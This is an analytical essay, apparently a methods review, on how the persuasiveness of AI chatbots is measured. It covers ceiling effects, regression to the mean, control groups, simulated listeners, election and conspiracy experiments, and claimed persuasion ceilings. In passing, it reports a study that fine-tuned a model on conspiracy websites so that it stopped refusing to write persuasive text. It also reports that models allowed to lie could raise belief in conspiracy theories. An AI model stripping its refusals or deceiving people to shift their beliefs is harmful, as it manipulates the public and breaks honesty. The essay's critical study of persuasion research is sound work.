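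Changing the question left far more room for scores to rise than adding points to the scale did. In the last two experiments, the researchers asked what people would sacrifice for their position, such as a friendship or their freedom, and fewer than 1 percent of the control group reached the maximum. They also asked how confidently people would defend it in settings such as a live interview, and about 13 percent reached the maximum. But these questions measure something other than agreement, since an argument could persuade someone that a claim is true without making them more willing to make sacrifices for it.

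Researchers can also correct for the ceiling after collecting the answers. A tobit model treats an answer of 7 as "7 or higher". It assumes that people's underlying attitudes follow a bell curve that can extend past the end of the scale, and estimates the centre of that curve from the answers below 7 and the share of people at 7.

Suppose underlying attitudes average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and an argument raises everyone's attitude by one point. Ignoring rounding, the average answer rises by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2, while the share of people who answer 7 grows from 31 to 50 percent. A tobit model would recover the full point if its assumptions held.

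Those assumptions are hard to check because they concern people whose exact attitudes the scale didn't record. Someone who completely supports a claim may have no stronger attitude to move to. And a researcher who wants to know how many people will vote differently has little use for an estimate of how much stronger existing supporters' attitudes would be on a longer scale.

### Language models as the audience

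Many researchers now test persuasion without human participants, using one language model to generate arguments for a claim and another, the listener, to rate its agreement. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) used this method with claims from Anthropic's study and other sources. The listener models rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers measured persuasion by normalised change, dividing each rise by the distance from the starting rating to 5 and each fall by the distance from the starting rating to 1.

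Bozdag and colleagues explain that without this adjustment, a persuader would get more credit for listeners who start out neutral or opposed, since they can rise further. The adjustment instead gives more credit for a one-point rise the closer a listener starts to the top. Moving a listener from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as moving one from 1 to 5, while moving one from 2 to 3 scores only a third. On such a short scale, a small shift in a supporter can count for more than an opponent's change of mind. Listeners who start at 5 remain in the average and score zero at best, so the ceiling still affects the result.

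Simulated listeners can start from the same opinion for every persuader, which human studies can't arrange. For each claim, Bozdag and colleagues gave a listener the same opening message and starting rating whichever model was trying to persuade it, so differences between persuaders couldn't come from their listeners' starting ratings. Adjusting for starting ratings matters more when comparing listeners, because different models start with different opinions.

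It remains uncertain whether simulated listeners respond to arguments as people do. Anthropic tried to automate its own study in 2024 and found that the models' scores didn't correlate well with the human ones. The company suggested that models might favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

Bozdag and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku more persuasive than Claude 2, the same order as in Anthropic's human study. They describe this as preliminary support for their method, but the support is weak because two unrelated rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six.

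Bozdag and colleagues had less success when they showed models pairs of Anthropic's arguments and asked which one people had found more persuasive. GPT-4o was right 54.6 percent of the time and Llama-3-70B 49.3 percent, when guessing would give 50. Restricting the test to pairs whose human scores differed by more than a point raised the accuracy to only about 55 percent. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that models are poor judges of persuasiveness and that simulated conversations work better. However, the human scores may partly explain the low accuracy. Each came from just three readers and depended on how much room those readers had to move up the scale, which nobody could tell from the text of the argument.

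Language models predict persuasion poorly even when they know where the reader started. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, gave models a claim, an argument and a reader's first rating from Anthropic's data, and asked them to predict the second rating. The models kept predicting a rise, whatever the argument. With a simple prompt, their typical error was 1.55 points, which is large given that most readers moved by one point or less. A small neural network trained on part of the data reduced the error to 0.82 points, perhaps mostly by learning how little people usually move.

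GPT-4o made the same mistake in the reanalysis by Gong and colleagues, where it had to identify the cases in which a reader's rating had risen by more than a point. It caught 98 percent of them, but only because it answered yes nearly every time, and about two thirds of its yes answers were wrong. A simulated audience with this tendency will make every persuader look effective and may fail to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

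Moore and colleagues tested for that. They had a crude program try to persuade simulated listeners by repeating a single sentence, which stated that the proposition was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the listener moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener moved by 89 points on a 100-point scale after the repeated sentence and by less than one point after GPT-5's arguments.

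The simulated listeners also responded unevenly to opposing arguments. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue for giving felons back the right to vote, a listener that started at 1 out of 100 rose to 93, but when GPT-5 argued against it, a listener that started at 99 didn't move. A benchmark that tested only one side of this question could rate GPT-5 as either very persuasive or not persuasive at all. Normalised gain would not correct for this, because both listeners had the same headroom, nearly the whole scale.

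As an alternative, Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that has a set of linked beliefs and updates the probability of each one after every argument. They then used each kind of listener to rank the crude program against five leading models from late 2025 and 2026. The crude program came first of six with one kind of language-model listener and second with another, but last with the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also appeared much less persuasive with the new listener than with the others. A laboratory could therefore change its ranking of models by changing the simulated audience, even if it kept the claims, starting attitudes and formula the same.

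The main argument for the new listener is that it resists empty repetition, which is certainly more sensible than being swayed by it. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, also rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those of the ordinary language models. But a listener can look human in a transcript without changing its mind as a human would. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), another benchmark with simulated listeners, had three graduate students rate 400 dialogues on questions such as whether the listener gave specific personal reasons for its view. A listener could do well on all of these questions and still be far easier to persuade than a person.

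Moore and colleagues also compared the simulated listeners with people more directly. They started each listener with a real participant's beliefs, then measured how far its final beliefs were from the final beliefs of people who had started in a similar place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for both ordinary ones. On this measure, a listener that bare repetition could sway was almost as close to real people as one that resisted it. They regard this as a pilot result because it covers one proposition and 76 people.

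## Conspiracy believers and regression to the mean

Anthropic looked for opinions that were easy to change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) instead studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory. In two experiments, GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect remained two months later.

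Believers have plenty of room to move down the scale, so its lower limit is a minor problem. But because studies select them for their high initial ratings, regression to the mean would probably lower those ratings somewhat even without the AI.

### The experiment and its headline number

Each participant named a theory and explained why they found it convincing, so the model argued against something the person believed. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, describes the version of this procedure that the researchers later put on a public website, DebunkBot. An AI summarizes the visitor's account in a short statement, which the visitor rates from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The model then receives the theory, the rating and the visitor's reasons, and is instructed to persuade the visitor that the belief is unsupported.

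In the experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned people to either three rounds of conversation about their own theory or a conversation about something unrelated. Participants then rated their theory again. The main analyses cover the 2,044 believers who gave both ratings.

A 20 percent fall is 16 points for someone who starts at 80 but 11 points for someone who starts at 55. Because the model's arguments are meant to move people toward zero, a person's headroom equals their starting score, so the percentage fall equals normalised gain. Restricting the analysis to believers avoids dividing by very small starting scores, which can distort that measure.

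### Why high ratings fall on their own

If chance influences on a rating, such as mood, average out to zero and are unrelated from one rating to the next, the people who choose 85 will include some who usually choose 75 and some who usually choose 95. If most people's usual ratings are well below 85, the group will have more people who usually choose 75 than 95, so its average will drop when they answer again.

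The test-retest correlation, r, determines how big the drop is. This is the correlation between two answers from the same people when nothing relevant has happened in between. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in ratings, r is 0.8, and on average four fifths of a person's distance from the mean reflects their usual view. The other fifth disappears:

expected second answer = mean + r × (first answer − mean)

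If ratings in the whole population average 40 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, people who first answer 85 would be expected to average 40 + 0.8 × 45, or 76, the second time. That is a nine-point fall without any persuasion. The calculation assumes that the population's average and spread of ratings stay the same, and that the two answers are linearly related.

Less consistent answers produce a larger fall. For people who start at 85 in a population with a mean of 40:

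| Test-retest correlation | Expected second answer | Fall in points | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80.5 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 76 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 67 | 18 | 21% |

With a correlation of 0.6, noise alone would reproduce the headline result of the conspiracy study.

The mean in the formula should be the average rating in the population from which researchers selected their participants. Most Americans may give a low rating to the theory that NASA faked the moon landing, but people in this experiment rated a theory they had just said they found convincing. If such ratings average 75 before the researchers exclude anyone, a person at 85 should fall only to 83. Regression to the mean was therefore probably smaller in the conspiracy study than in the example.

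### What a control group removes

Suppose two randomly assigned groups of believers both start at 85. The control group falls to 76 through regression to the mean alone. The other group talks with the AI about its theory, and the AI's arguments lower each person's rating by a further 12 points, so this group falls to 64. Its raw pre/post shift is 21 points, or 25 percent of the starting rating. The treatment effect is the 12-point difference between the groups, or 14 percent of the starting rating.

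If the researchers instead compared the believers with a general sample that averages 40, that sample's average would stay at 40, so subtracting its change would not reduce the 21 points.

Researchers without a control group can reduce the problem by asking participants to rate their belief twice before the conversation. They select believers using the first rating and use the second as the starting attitude, so the regression happens between the two ratings. This doesn't correct for other reasons people's answers change.

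Data from the DebunkBot website show how hard it is to interpret a raw shift. After the conversation, 61 percent of visitors were less certain of their theory, 23 percent gave the same rating and 17 percent were more certain. Dollman describes this as a replication of the original reduction in certainty. But everyone on the site talked with the debunking model, so the data replicate only the pre/post shift.

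Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the overall fall, because the data include visitors with every starting attitude, even zero. In an unselected group, noise pushes about as many ratings up as down. Regression to the mean becomes a problem when someone looks at only part of the group. Ratings that began near 100 would tend to fall and those that began near zero would tend to rise, so the 17 percent of visitors who became more certain are weak evidence that debunking backfires.

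Other features of the site affect the ratings. The slider starts at 50, so someone who clicks through without touching it appears uncertain both times. The most common pair of answers, given by 9 percent of visitors, was 100 before and 100 after. Dollman suspects that people who report complete certainty either misunderstand the scale or are trolling. The site also invites visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, which may make refusing to change their minds feel like winning.

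### Three ways to use the first answer

Researchers who have a control group must still decide what to do with the first answer. They can ignore it and compare final ratings. They can compare change scores, another name for pre/post shifts. Or they can compare final ratings while adjusting for starting attitude, a method known as analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. One formula covers all three:

estimated effect = difference in final averages − b × difference in starting averages

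Ignoring the first answer sets b to 0, and using change scores sets it to 1. ANCOVA estimates b from how far apart people in the same group finish if they started one point apart. If answers change only because of noise, b is about equal to r.

Suppose that, by chance, the people who talk with the AI start at an average of 83 and the control group starts at 80. They finish at 68 and 78. Comparing only the final ratings gives an effect of 10 points, while comparing change scores gives 13. With b at 0.8, ANCOVA gives 10 + 0.8 × 3, or 12.4. Change scores overcorrect here because part of the three-point gap at the start was noise that would have disappeared anyway.

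Final ratings alone, change scores and ANCOVA give the same answer on average across many randomised experiments, but they differ in precision. With a test-retest correlation of 0.8, change scores need 40 percent as many participants as final ratings alone, and ANCOVA needs 36 percent. With a correlation of 0.4, ANCOVA needs 84 percent as many but change scores need 120 percent, so researchers would do better to ignore the first rating than to subtract it from the final one. For a correlation of r, the proportions are 2(1 − r) for change scores and 1 − r² for ANCOVA. Low correlations are more likely in studies of believers, because selecting people from the top half of a scale removes much of the real difference between them but leaves the noise.

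A simple precaution is to run several analyses and check whether they agree. The supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* includes three analyses of the same intervention: an ordinary linear regression, an ANCOVA and a mixed-effects model. It also includes a separate analysis of whether people converted.

Without random assignment, the methods can lead to different conclusions. In 1967 the psychologist Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June. The average weight of each sex stays the same. One statistician compares change scores and finds no difference between the sexes. Another adjusts for September weight and finds that men gained more than women who started at the same weight. If men average 75 kilograms and women 60, and b is 0.8, the adjusted difference is 15 − 0.8 × 15, or 3 kilograms.

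In Lord's paradox, two statisticians study the same data on men's and women's weights and reach different conclusions, because one compares average changes and the other adjusts for starting weight. Neither makes an arithmetical mistake. A man and a woman who both start at 67 kilograms are fairly light for a man and fairly heavy for a woman, so the man will tend to gain weight and the woman to lose it. The same problem would arise if researchers compared believers who chose to talk with a chatbot against believers who declined. The right method would depend on how each group would have changed without the chatbot, which researchers can't learn from the ratings. Random assignment avoids the paradox because both groups then have the same expected starting average.

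### Whether the firmest believers move most

Plotting each person's change in attitude against their starting attitude is a misleading way to find out who is easiest to persuade, because the first rating is used to calculate both. An accidentally high first rating exaggerates both the starting attitude and the later fall. If nobody is persuaded and the ratings are equally spread out both times, the slope is r − 1, where r is the correlation between the first and second ratings. If r is 0.8, people who start ten points higher will fall two points more on average.

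This complicates an encouraging result from Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Their two experiments involved 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations with an AI reduced confidence in those claims compared with both a control conversation and a statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among those who started out most convinced. The controls make the average effect credible, but regression to the mean would produce larger decreases among the most convinced even if the AI affected everyone equally.

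A fair test compares how strongly the drop in belief depends on starting belief in each randomly assigned group. Suppose that for every extra ten points of starting belief, the drop grows by two points in the control group and by five among people who discussed their theory with the AI. Regression to the mean can't explain the extra three points, but they may still arise because people who start higher have further to fall.

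The 2024 conspiracy study makes the more modest claim that belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Testing this claim requires only comparing treated and control participants within that group.

### A shift that the control group matched

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, an October 2026 study, contains a clear example of a pre/post shift that disappears when compared with a control group. The study tested which kinds of training make a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, and finally on pairs of more and less successful arguments from the same data.

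The analysis covers 835 people, each of whom read about ten political topics. Some read personalised texts by GPT-4 or one of the three trained versions of Llama, while the control group read one neutral sentence per topic. Everyone rated their agreement with each statement before and after reading.

| Text | Average pre/post shift | Shift minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence (control) | 0.056 | – |
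| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |
| Llama, conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Llama, plus preference pairs | 0.185 | 0.129 |

People in the control group, who read a single neutral sentence, moved just as far as people in the GPT-4 group. Without that comparison, GPT-4 would have appeared to persuade people, because the 95 percent confidence interval for its average shift, adjusted for starting attitude, runs from 0.019 to 0.089 and excludes zero.

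The subtraction also changes how much the training seems to have helped. The paper reports that training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 73 percent over conspiracy training alone (0.178 versus 0.103). Comparing the treatment effects instead (0.122 versus 0.046) gives an increase of about 160 percent.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the control group's shift, because the researchers didn't select people by their starting attitudes. The neutral sentences may explain it, since each asserted the claim, for example that the US should expand the Supreme Court. If reading that assertion moved the control group slightly toward agreement, the study slightly understates the effect of all four models.

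The size of these shifts is hard to judge because the paper calls its attitude scale continuous but doesn't give the end points. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, like the study's political orientation scale, GPT-4's shift of 0.055 would be about 1.4 percent of the range. Comparisons between the groups don't depend on the end points.

The paper also doesn't state whether the texts argued for or against the claims. The score is the final rating minus the first, so a text that successfully argued against a claim would have lowered the average. The models probably argued in favour throughout, because the neutral sentences all affirm the claims and the training instruction was to write a more persuasive version of the user's text.

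The researchers used ANCOVA with the change in attitude as the outcome. When the analysis adjusts for starting attitude, this gives the same treatment effect as using the final rating, but it changes the meaning of the coefficient on starting attitude. That coefficient wasn't significantly different from zero, which led the researchers to question whether the adjustment was useful. But a coefficient near zero means that people who started one point apart also finished about one point apart, so first answers predicted final ones very well. Averaging over ten topics had probably removed much of the noise that causes regression to the mean.

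The relationship between starting attitude and change differed between groups (p < 0.001). Regression to the mean should affect every randomly assigned group equally, so this difference is good evidence that the persuasive effect varied with people's starting attitudes. The direction of that variation is less clear. According to the regression coefficients, the effects of GPT-4 and the final version of Llama shrank as starting agreement rose, as would happen if people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

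The paper's estimates for particular starting attitudes contradict those coefficients. They put GPT-4 0.127 ahead of the control group at the middle starting attitude, and this lead grows as agreement rises. But the adjusted averages for the two groups differ by only 0.003. The gap between the final version of Llama and the control group is very close to 0.127, so the paper may have labelled the wrong pair of groups. Another contrast has the same problem. The paper reports that the final version of Llama is 0.121 behind the previous one, although the final version's average is slightly higher. The control group is almost exactly 0.121 behind that previous version.

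Regression to the mean may also help explain why the final stage of training added so little. The researchers built the preference pairs from arguments for the same claim whose scores in Anthropic's data differed by more than two points, with the higher-scoring argument as the winner. Most of Anthropic's readers moved by one point or not at all, so a gap that large often reflects an unusual reader rather than a better argument. With new readers, many of the winners would probably do no better than the losers. The paper suggests another plausible reason, that the previous stage had already used the same data.

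### Corrections and replications

*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, by Phelan, summarises a warning that *Science* issued to readers in 2026 about errors in the original conspiracy study. The researchers had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

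They released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the estimated reduction is still about 20 percent. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a press summary of the original article, had counted 2,190 believers. Screening is especially important here because it determines how far above the mean the participants start. A screening error that affects both groups equally changes whom the result describes but leaves the comparison fair, but an error that removes different kinds of people from each group can create an effect where there is none.

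Independent replication protects against such errors better than reanalysis by the original researchers does. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that experiments with Dartmouth College students had reproduced the results twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Several other experiments support the same conclusion. *Just the facts* varied the conversations across eight treatment groups, with 1,297 participants, and found that the effect persisted under most of the variations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the effect also occurs when people think the AI is human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 believers and found that belief fell relative to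 control groups selected in the same way. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on that study and the election study, so those two are less independent than Nyhan's.

Changes in belief are harder to measure for new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. People who formed an opinion only days ago will probably answer less consistently than people who have doubted the moon landing for decades. A lower test-retest correlation means more regression to the mean, so a raw fall in belief is even less informative for a new theory than for an old one.

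In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, rather than firm believers, and told language models to argue either for or against it. When prompts allowed lying, the models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against a theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

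Choosing people who are uncertain about a conspiracy theory leaves room for their ratings to move in both directions, but the ratings can still drift toward the population mean, which for most conspiracy theories is probably below the midpoint. Suppose arguments for and against a theory each move people by 12 points, while regression to the mean lowers everyone's rating by 3. The raw shifts would be 9 points up and 15 points down, making debunking look stronger than it is. Comparing the two groups gives the correct total effect of 24 points, but measuring each argument's share requires a third group that hears neither argument.

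## British political conversations: average effects and effects on opponents

Unlike the conspiracy experiments, which selected people by what they already believed, Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British politics accepted people whatever their starting attitude. They could therefore report a model's average effect both on all participants and on those who had disagreed. The most persuasive configurations they tested moved participants by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and moved those who had disagreed by 26.1 points.

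The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The 42,357 people who took part are counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once. Each participant rated a stance from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model that argued for the stance, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Treatment effects are relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

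The effect depended heavily on the model. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by 1.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. All three experiments included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored between 8.4 and 8.6 points each time, even though the mix of issues changed. So persuasion scores can be very reproducible when researchers keep the scale, the comparison condition and the source of participants the same.

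### What a percentage gain means in points

Hackenburg and colleagues report that extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a better prompt up to 27 percent. Both figures are proportional increases in a treatment effect that was initially less than ten points, not shares of people persuaded.

The 51 percent gain is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The 27 percent gain came from telling models to focus on facts and evidence, compared with telling them only to be as persuasive as they could.

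| Change | Effect before | Effect after | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 | 51% |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | 8.62 | 11.76 | 3.14 | 36% |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.34 | 10.60 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Reward model added to GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 | 12% |

Switching to the newer GPT-4o added slightly more points than the reward model added to Llama. The percentage increase is much smaller only because the older GPT-4o was already more persuasive than Llama. Percentages make improvements to weak models look large, so points are the better measure for anyone worried about the effect on the public. Percentages would describe a training method well if it multiplied every model's effect by the same factor, but the reward model added far less to GPT-4.5's effect than to Llama's, in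 both points and percentage terms.

A percentage gain also depends on the comparison condition. In the first experiment, some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved them 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation moved people 2.9 points further. The effect of a GPT-4o conversation is therefore about 9 points relative to the control group but only about 3 relative to the message. If a new training method added three points to the conversation's effect, the effect would increase by about a third under the first comparison and roughly double under the second.

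### One set of models, two headline numbers

To find the most persuasive configurations, the researchers used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict how much attitudes would change. The predictions were based on the AI model, its training, its prompt and whether it had personal information about the participant. The researchers then took the 500 conversations with the highest predicted change and measured how much attitudes had actually changed, relative to the control group.

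The prediction for each conversation came from a forest fitted without that conversation. Picking the 500 conversations with the biggest observed shifts would have exaggerated the result because of regression to the mean.

| Configurations | Everyone | People who first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those tested | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Most persuasive | 15.9 | 26.1 |

In both rows, participants who initially disagreed moved about 1.6 times as far as participants overall. An average configuration tested on opponents therefore scores almost the same as one of the best configurations tested on everyone.

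The overall effect is a weighted average of the effect on opponents and the effect on everyone else. If 40 percent of the audience initially disagreed, the other 60 percent must have moved by about 9 points on average to produce the overall effect of 15.9 points. The same models would then have an average effect of about 21 points on an audience in which 70 percent disagreed. The estimate for opponents is also less precise because it uses only some of the 500 conversations.

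Opponents have more headroom, which could account for much of the gap. In the third experiment, final ratings after a persuasive conversation averaged between 68 and 75, depending on the prompt. Subtracting an effect of about 10 points suggests that people would otherwise have averaged roughly 60, leaving 40 points of headroom. An effect of 15.9 points would close about 40 percent of that headroom. If opponents started at an average of 25, their effect of 26.1 points would close about 35 percent of their headroom. Opponents therefore look much easier to persuade than everyone else when the effect is measured in points, but might be slightly harder to persuade when it is measured by normalised gain, the share of headroom closed.

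The choice between points and percentages matters here too. Moving from an average configuration to the most persuasive ones added 6.5 points for all participants and 10.9 points for opponents, but the increase was about 70 percent in both cases. (The paper gives 74.3 percent for opponents, but the rounded effects it reports give about 72 percent.) So it is unclear whether optimising a model makes it especially good at winning over opponents or just more persuasive in general.

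### Elections and opponents who hardly moved

People don't necessarily change their ratings much, even when the scale leaves them room to. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with an AI in August and September 2024, about two months before the presidential election. The AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after three rounds of conversation. The conversations moved preferences by only about two or three points.

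Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced much larger effects. Among people who initially favoured another candidate, the share who said they would vote for the AI's candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. In the United States, the AI changed vote choice by about 2 percentage points, with no significant difference between supporters and opponents of its candidate. The size of the gap between countries on the 100-point scale is less clear. In replies to the journal's referees, the researchers put the Canadian and Polish effects at two to three times the American one in one passage and imply a tenfold difference in another.

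In all three countries, the AI changed opponents' ratings of the candidate more than supporters' ratings. Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, raised the problem of ceiling effects and suggested excluding people who already gave the AI's candidate the highest possible rating. Lin and colleagues agreed that ceilings had probably lowered their estimates. They replied that most supporters had started at or very near the top of the scale, while all opponents had started far from it, and that this was one reason for analysing the two groups separately.

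The ceiling can therefore explain why the AI did little to strengthen support among people who already backed its candidate, but not why opponents in the United States moved so little. A Trump supporter who starts at 95 has 95 points of headroom when the AI argues for Harris. A three-point move would be a normalised gain of 0.03, about a tenth of the figure suggested above for British opponents.

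Entrenched views are a better explanation. Before the same American election, the researchers ran an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. According to a referee's summary, support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics also tended to move less.

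People may resist because they are loyal to a candidate or because they have already heard the arguments. The Canadian and Polish experiments offer some support for the second explanation, because the AI became significantly less persuasive when researchers told it not to use facts and evidence. In Britain, too, the most persuasive prompt was the one that asked for facts and evidence. If much of the AI's effect comes from new information, it should have less effect on voters who have followed a candidate for years and have less left to learn.

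The comparison between countries can't settle the matter, because the experiments differed in several ways. Lin and colleagues point out that the United States has a two-party contest, unlike Canada and Poland. They also suspect that their American prompt gave the AI conflicting goals, since it said both to win over the other candidate's supporters and to discourage them from voting. And they had participants discuss the topic that mattered most to them, on which participants' opinions may have been firmest.

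### What the referees asked about the scale

Another referee doubted that moving from 100 to 98 means much, since that person will almost certainly still vote the same way. The researchers responded with results from a separate question, which asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. These changes are small, but they show that the movement was not limited to people at the ends of the scale becoming slightly less certain.

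Nai and Vargiu also questioned what the middle of the scale meant. Someone at 50 might like both candidates, dislike both or have no interest in either. They suggested that the scale might exaggerate the effect of persuasion by forcing a contrast between the candidates. Lin and colleagues replied that answers to the voting question, which let people choose a third candidate or not vote, had changed to a similar degree.

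This reply makes exaggeration less of a concern, but a point on this scale still differs from a point in the British experiments. Americans who came to think better of Harris could record it only by moving their answer away from Trump, even if their opinion of him hadn't changed, whereas British participants could come to like a policy without liking anything else less. The gap between 3 points in the United States and 9.4 in Britain therefore reflects both how persuasive the conversations were and how the questions were asked.

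The American experiment also had no neutral group. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump AI. If opinions would otherwise have stayed the same, the pro-Harris AI raised that share by about 2 points and the pro-Trump AI lowered it by about 1. The treatment effect in the British experiments is the difference between one persuader and no persuasion, so comparing the two numbers directly would make the American conversations look more effective than they were.

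Without a neutral group, it is also hard to say exactly how much more opponents moved than supporters. As with the arguments for and against conspiracy theories, noise may make ratings drift toward the middle of the scale, which would make the AI look more persuasive with opponents and less persuasive with supporters. The drift may be small, since few people in such a polarised sample start near the middle, but even half a point matters when effects are only two or three points.

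### The 12-point ceiling

A persuasion score can stop rising because people have reached the end of the scale or because the persuaders have stopped improving. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) estimated a ceiling of about 12 percentage points for AI political messages, meaning the level at which the persuasive effect of larger models would plateau. They chose issues on which both Democrats and Republicans held fairly moderate average views, so most people had room to move far more than 12 points on the 100-point scale.

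The American experiment involved 25,982 people and 24 language models. Each person in the AI group read one message of roughly 200 words about one of ten policies, and the control group read nothing. The researchers asked for opinions only at the end, so they couldn't break the effect down by starting attitude. A model of average size moved people by 5.8 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it), or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would add as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

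A logarithmic curve keeps rising, however slowly, so it doesn't imply a ceiling by itself. The researchers based their argument for a ceiling on a further analysis, in which they scored messages, giving one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the correct side. Once they adjusted for these points, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had all three points, so increasing their size seemed unlikely to make them much more persuasive.

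But the marking scheme also has a ceiling effect. A dull but competent message and a brilliant one both get three out of three, so full marks don't show that a model has no room to improve. The researchers were cautious about this analysis because they had not randomly assigned model size or marks. They also warned that models trained to persuade might exceed 12 points, and that conversations might have stronger effects than single messages.

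Researchers can distinguish a scale limit from a plateau in ability by comparing models only on people whose starting attitudes leave plenty of room to move. If better models still score no higher, the scale limit does not explain the plateau. Researchers can also test different persuaders on the same scale. The British experiments did this a year later, and scores passed 12 points. The newer GPT-4o reached 12.7 when a reward model chose its replies, and the most persuasive configurations reached 15.9.

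These results rule out 12 points as a general limit on AI persuasion, but they don't refute the original estimate, which was for single messages by models without special training. In the British experiments, single messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models had effects 2.9 and 3.6 points larger, in a randomised comparison that used the same scale and the same kind of participant. The 2024 experiment used American issues and participants, so its scores are less directly comparable.

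Model size was also a poor guide to how persuasive new models would become. In the British data, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are about the same size, differed by roughly twice that. A chart of persuasiveness against size could therefore look flat while developers made their models more persuasive by training them differently.

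### Influence without an instruction to persuade

The models in these experiments were told to argue for one side, but most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one without such instructions. *DeliberationBench*, the 2026 test of how chatbots influence opinions on policy proposals, studied models that were not told to persuade. When a model has no assigned side, a shift toward the proposal isn't necessarily a success. Averages can also hide influence. If a chatbot moves half its users up 10 points and the other half down 10, the average shift is zero, even though everyone's opinion has changed.

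*DeliberationBench* also argues that the size of a shift doesn't show whether it is harmful. A chatbot may move someone 20 points by correcting a mistake about a policy's cost or by inventing a figure. The benchmark therefore compares chatbots' influence with the results of deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study an issue and discuss it together before giving their opinions again. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think its influence is benign.

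This standard has limits, since people can deliberate carefully and still reach a poor conclusion, and a chatbot can use bad arguments to move people toward the view they would reach by deliberating. But it distinguishes a chatbot that moves people 10 points toward that view from one that moves them 10 points away from it, even though both would get the same persuasion score.

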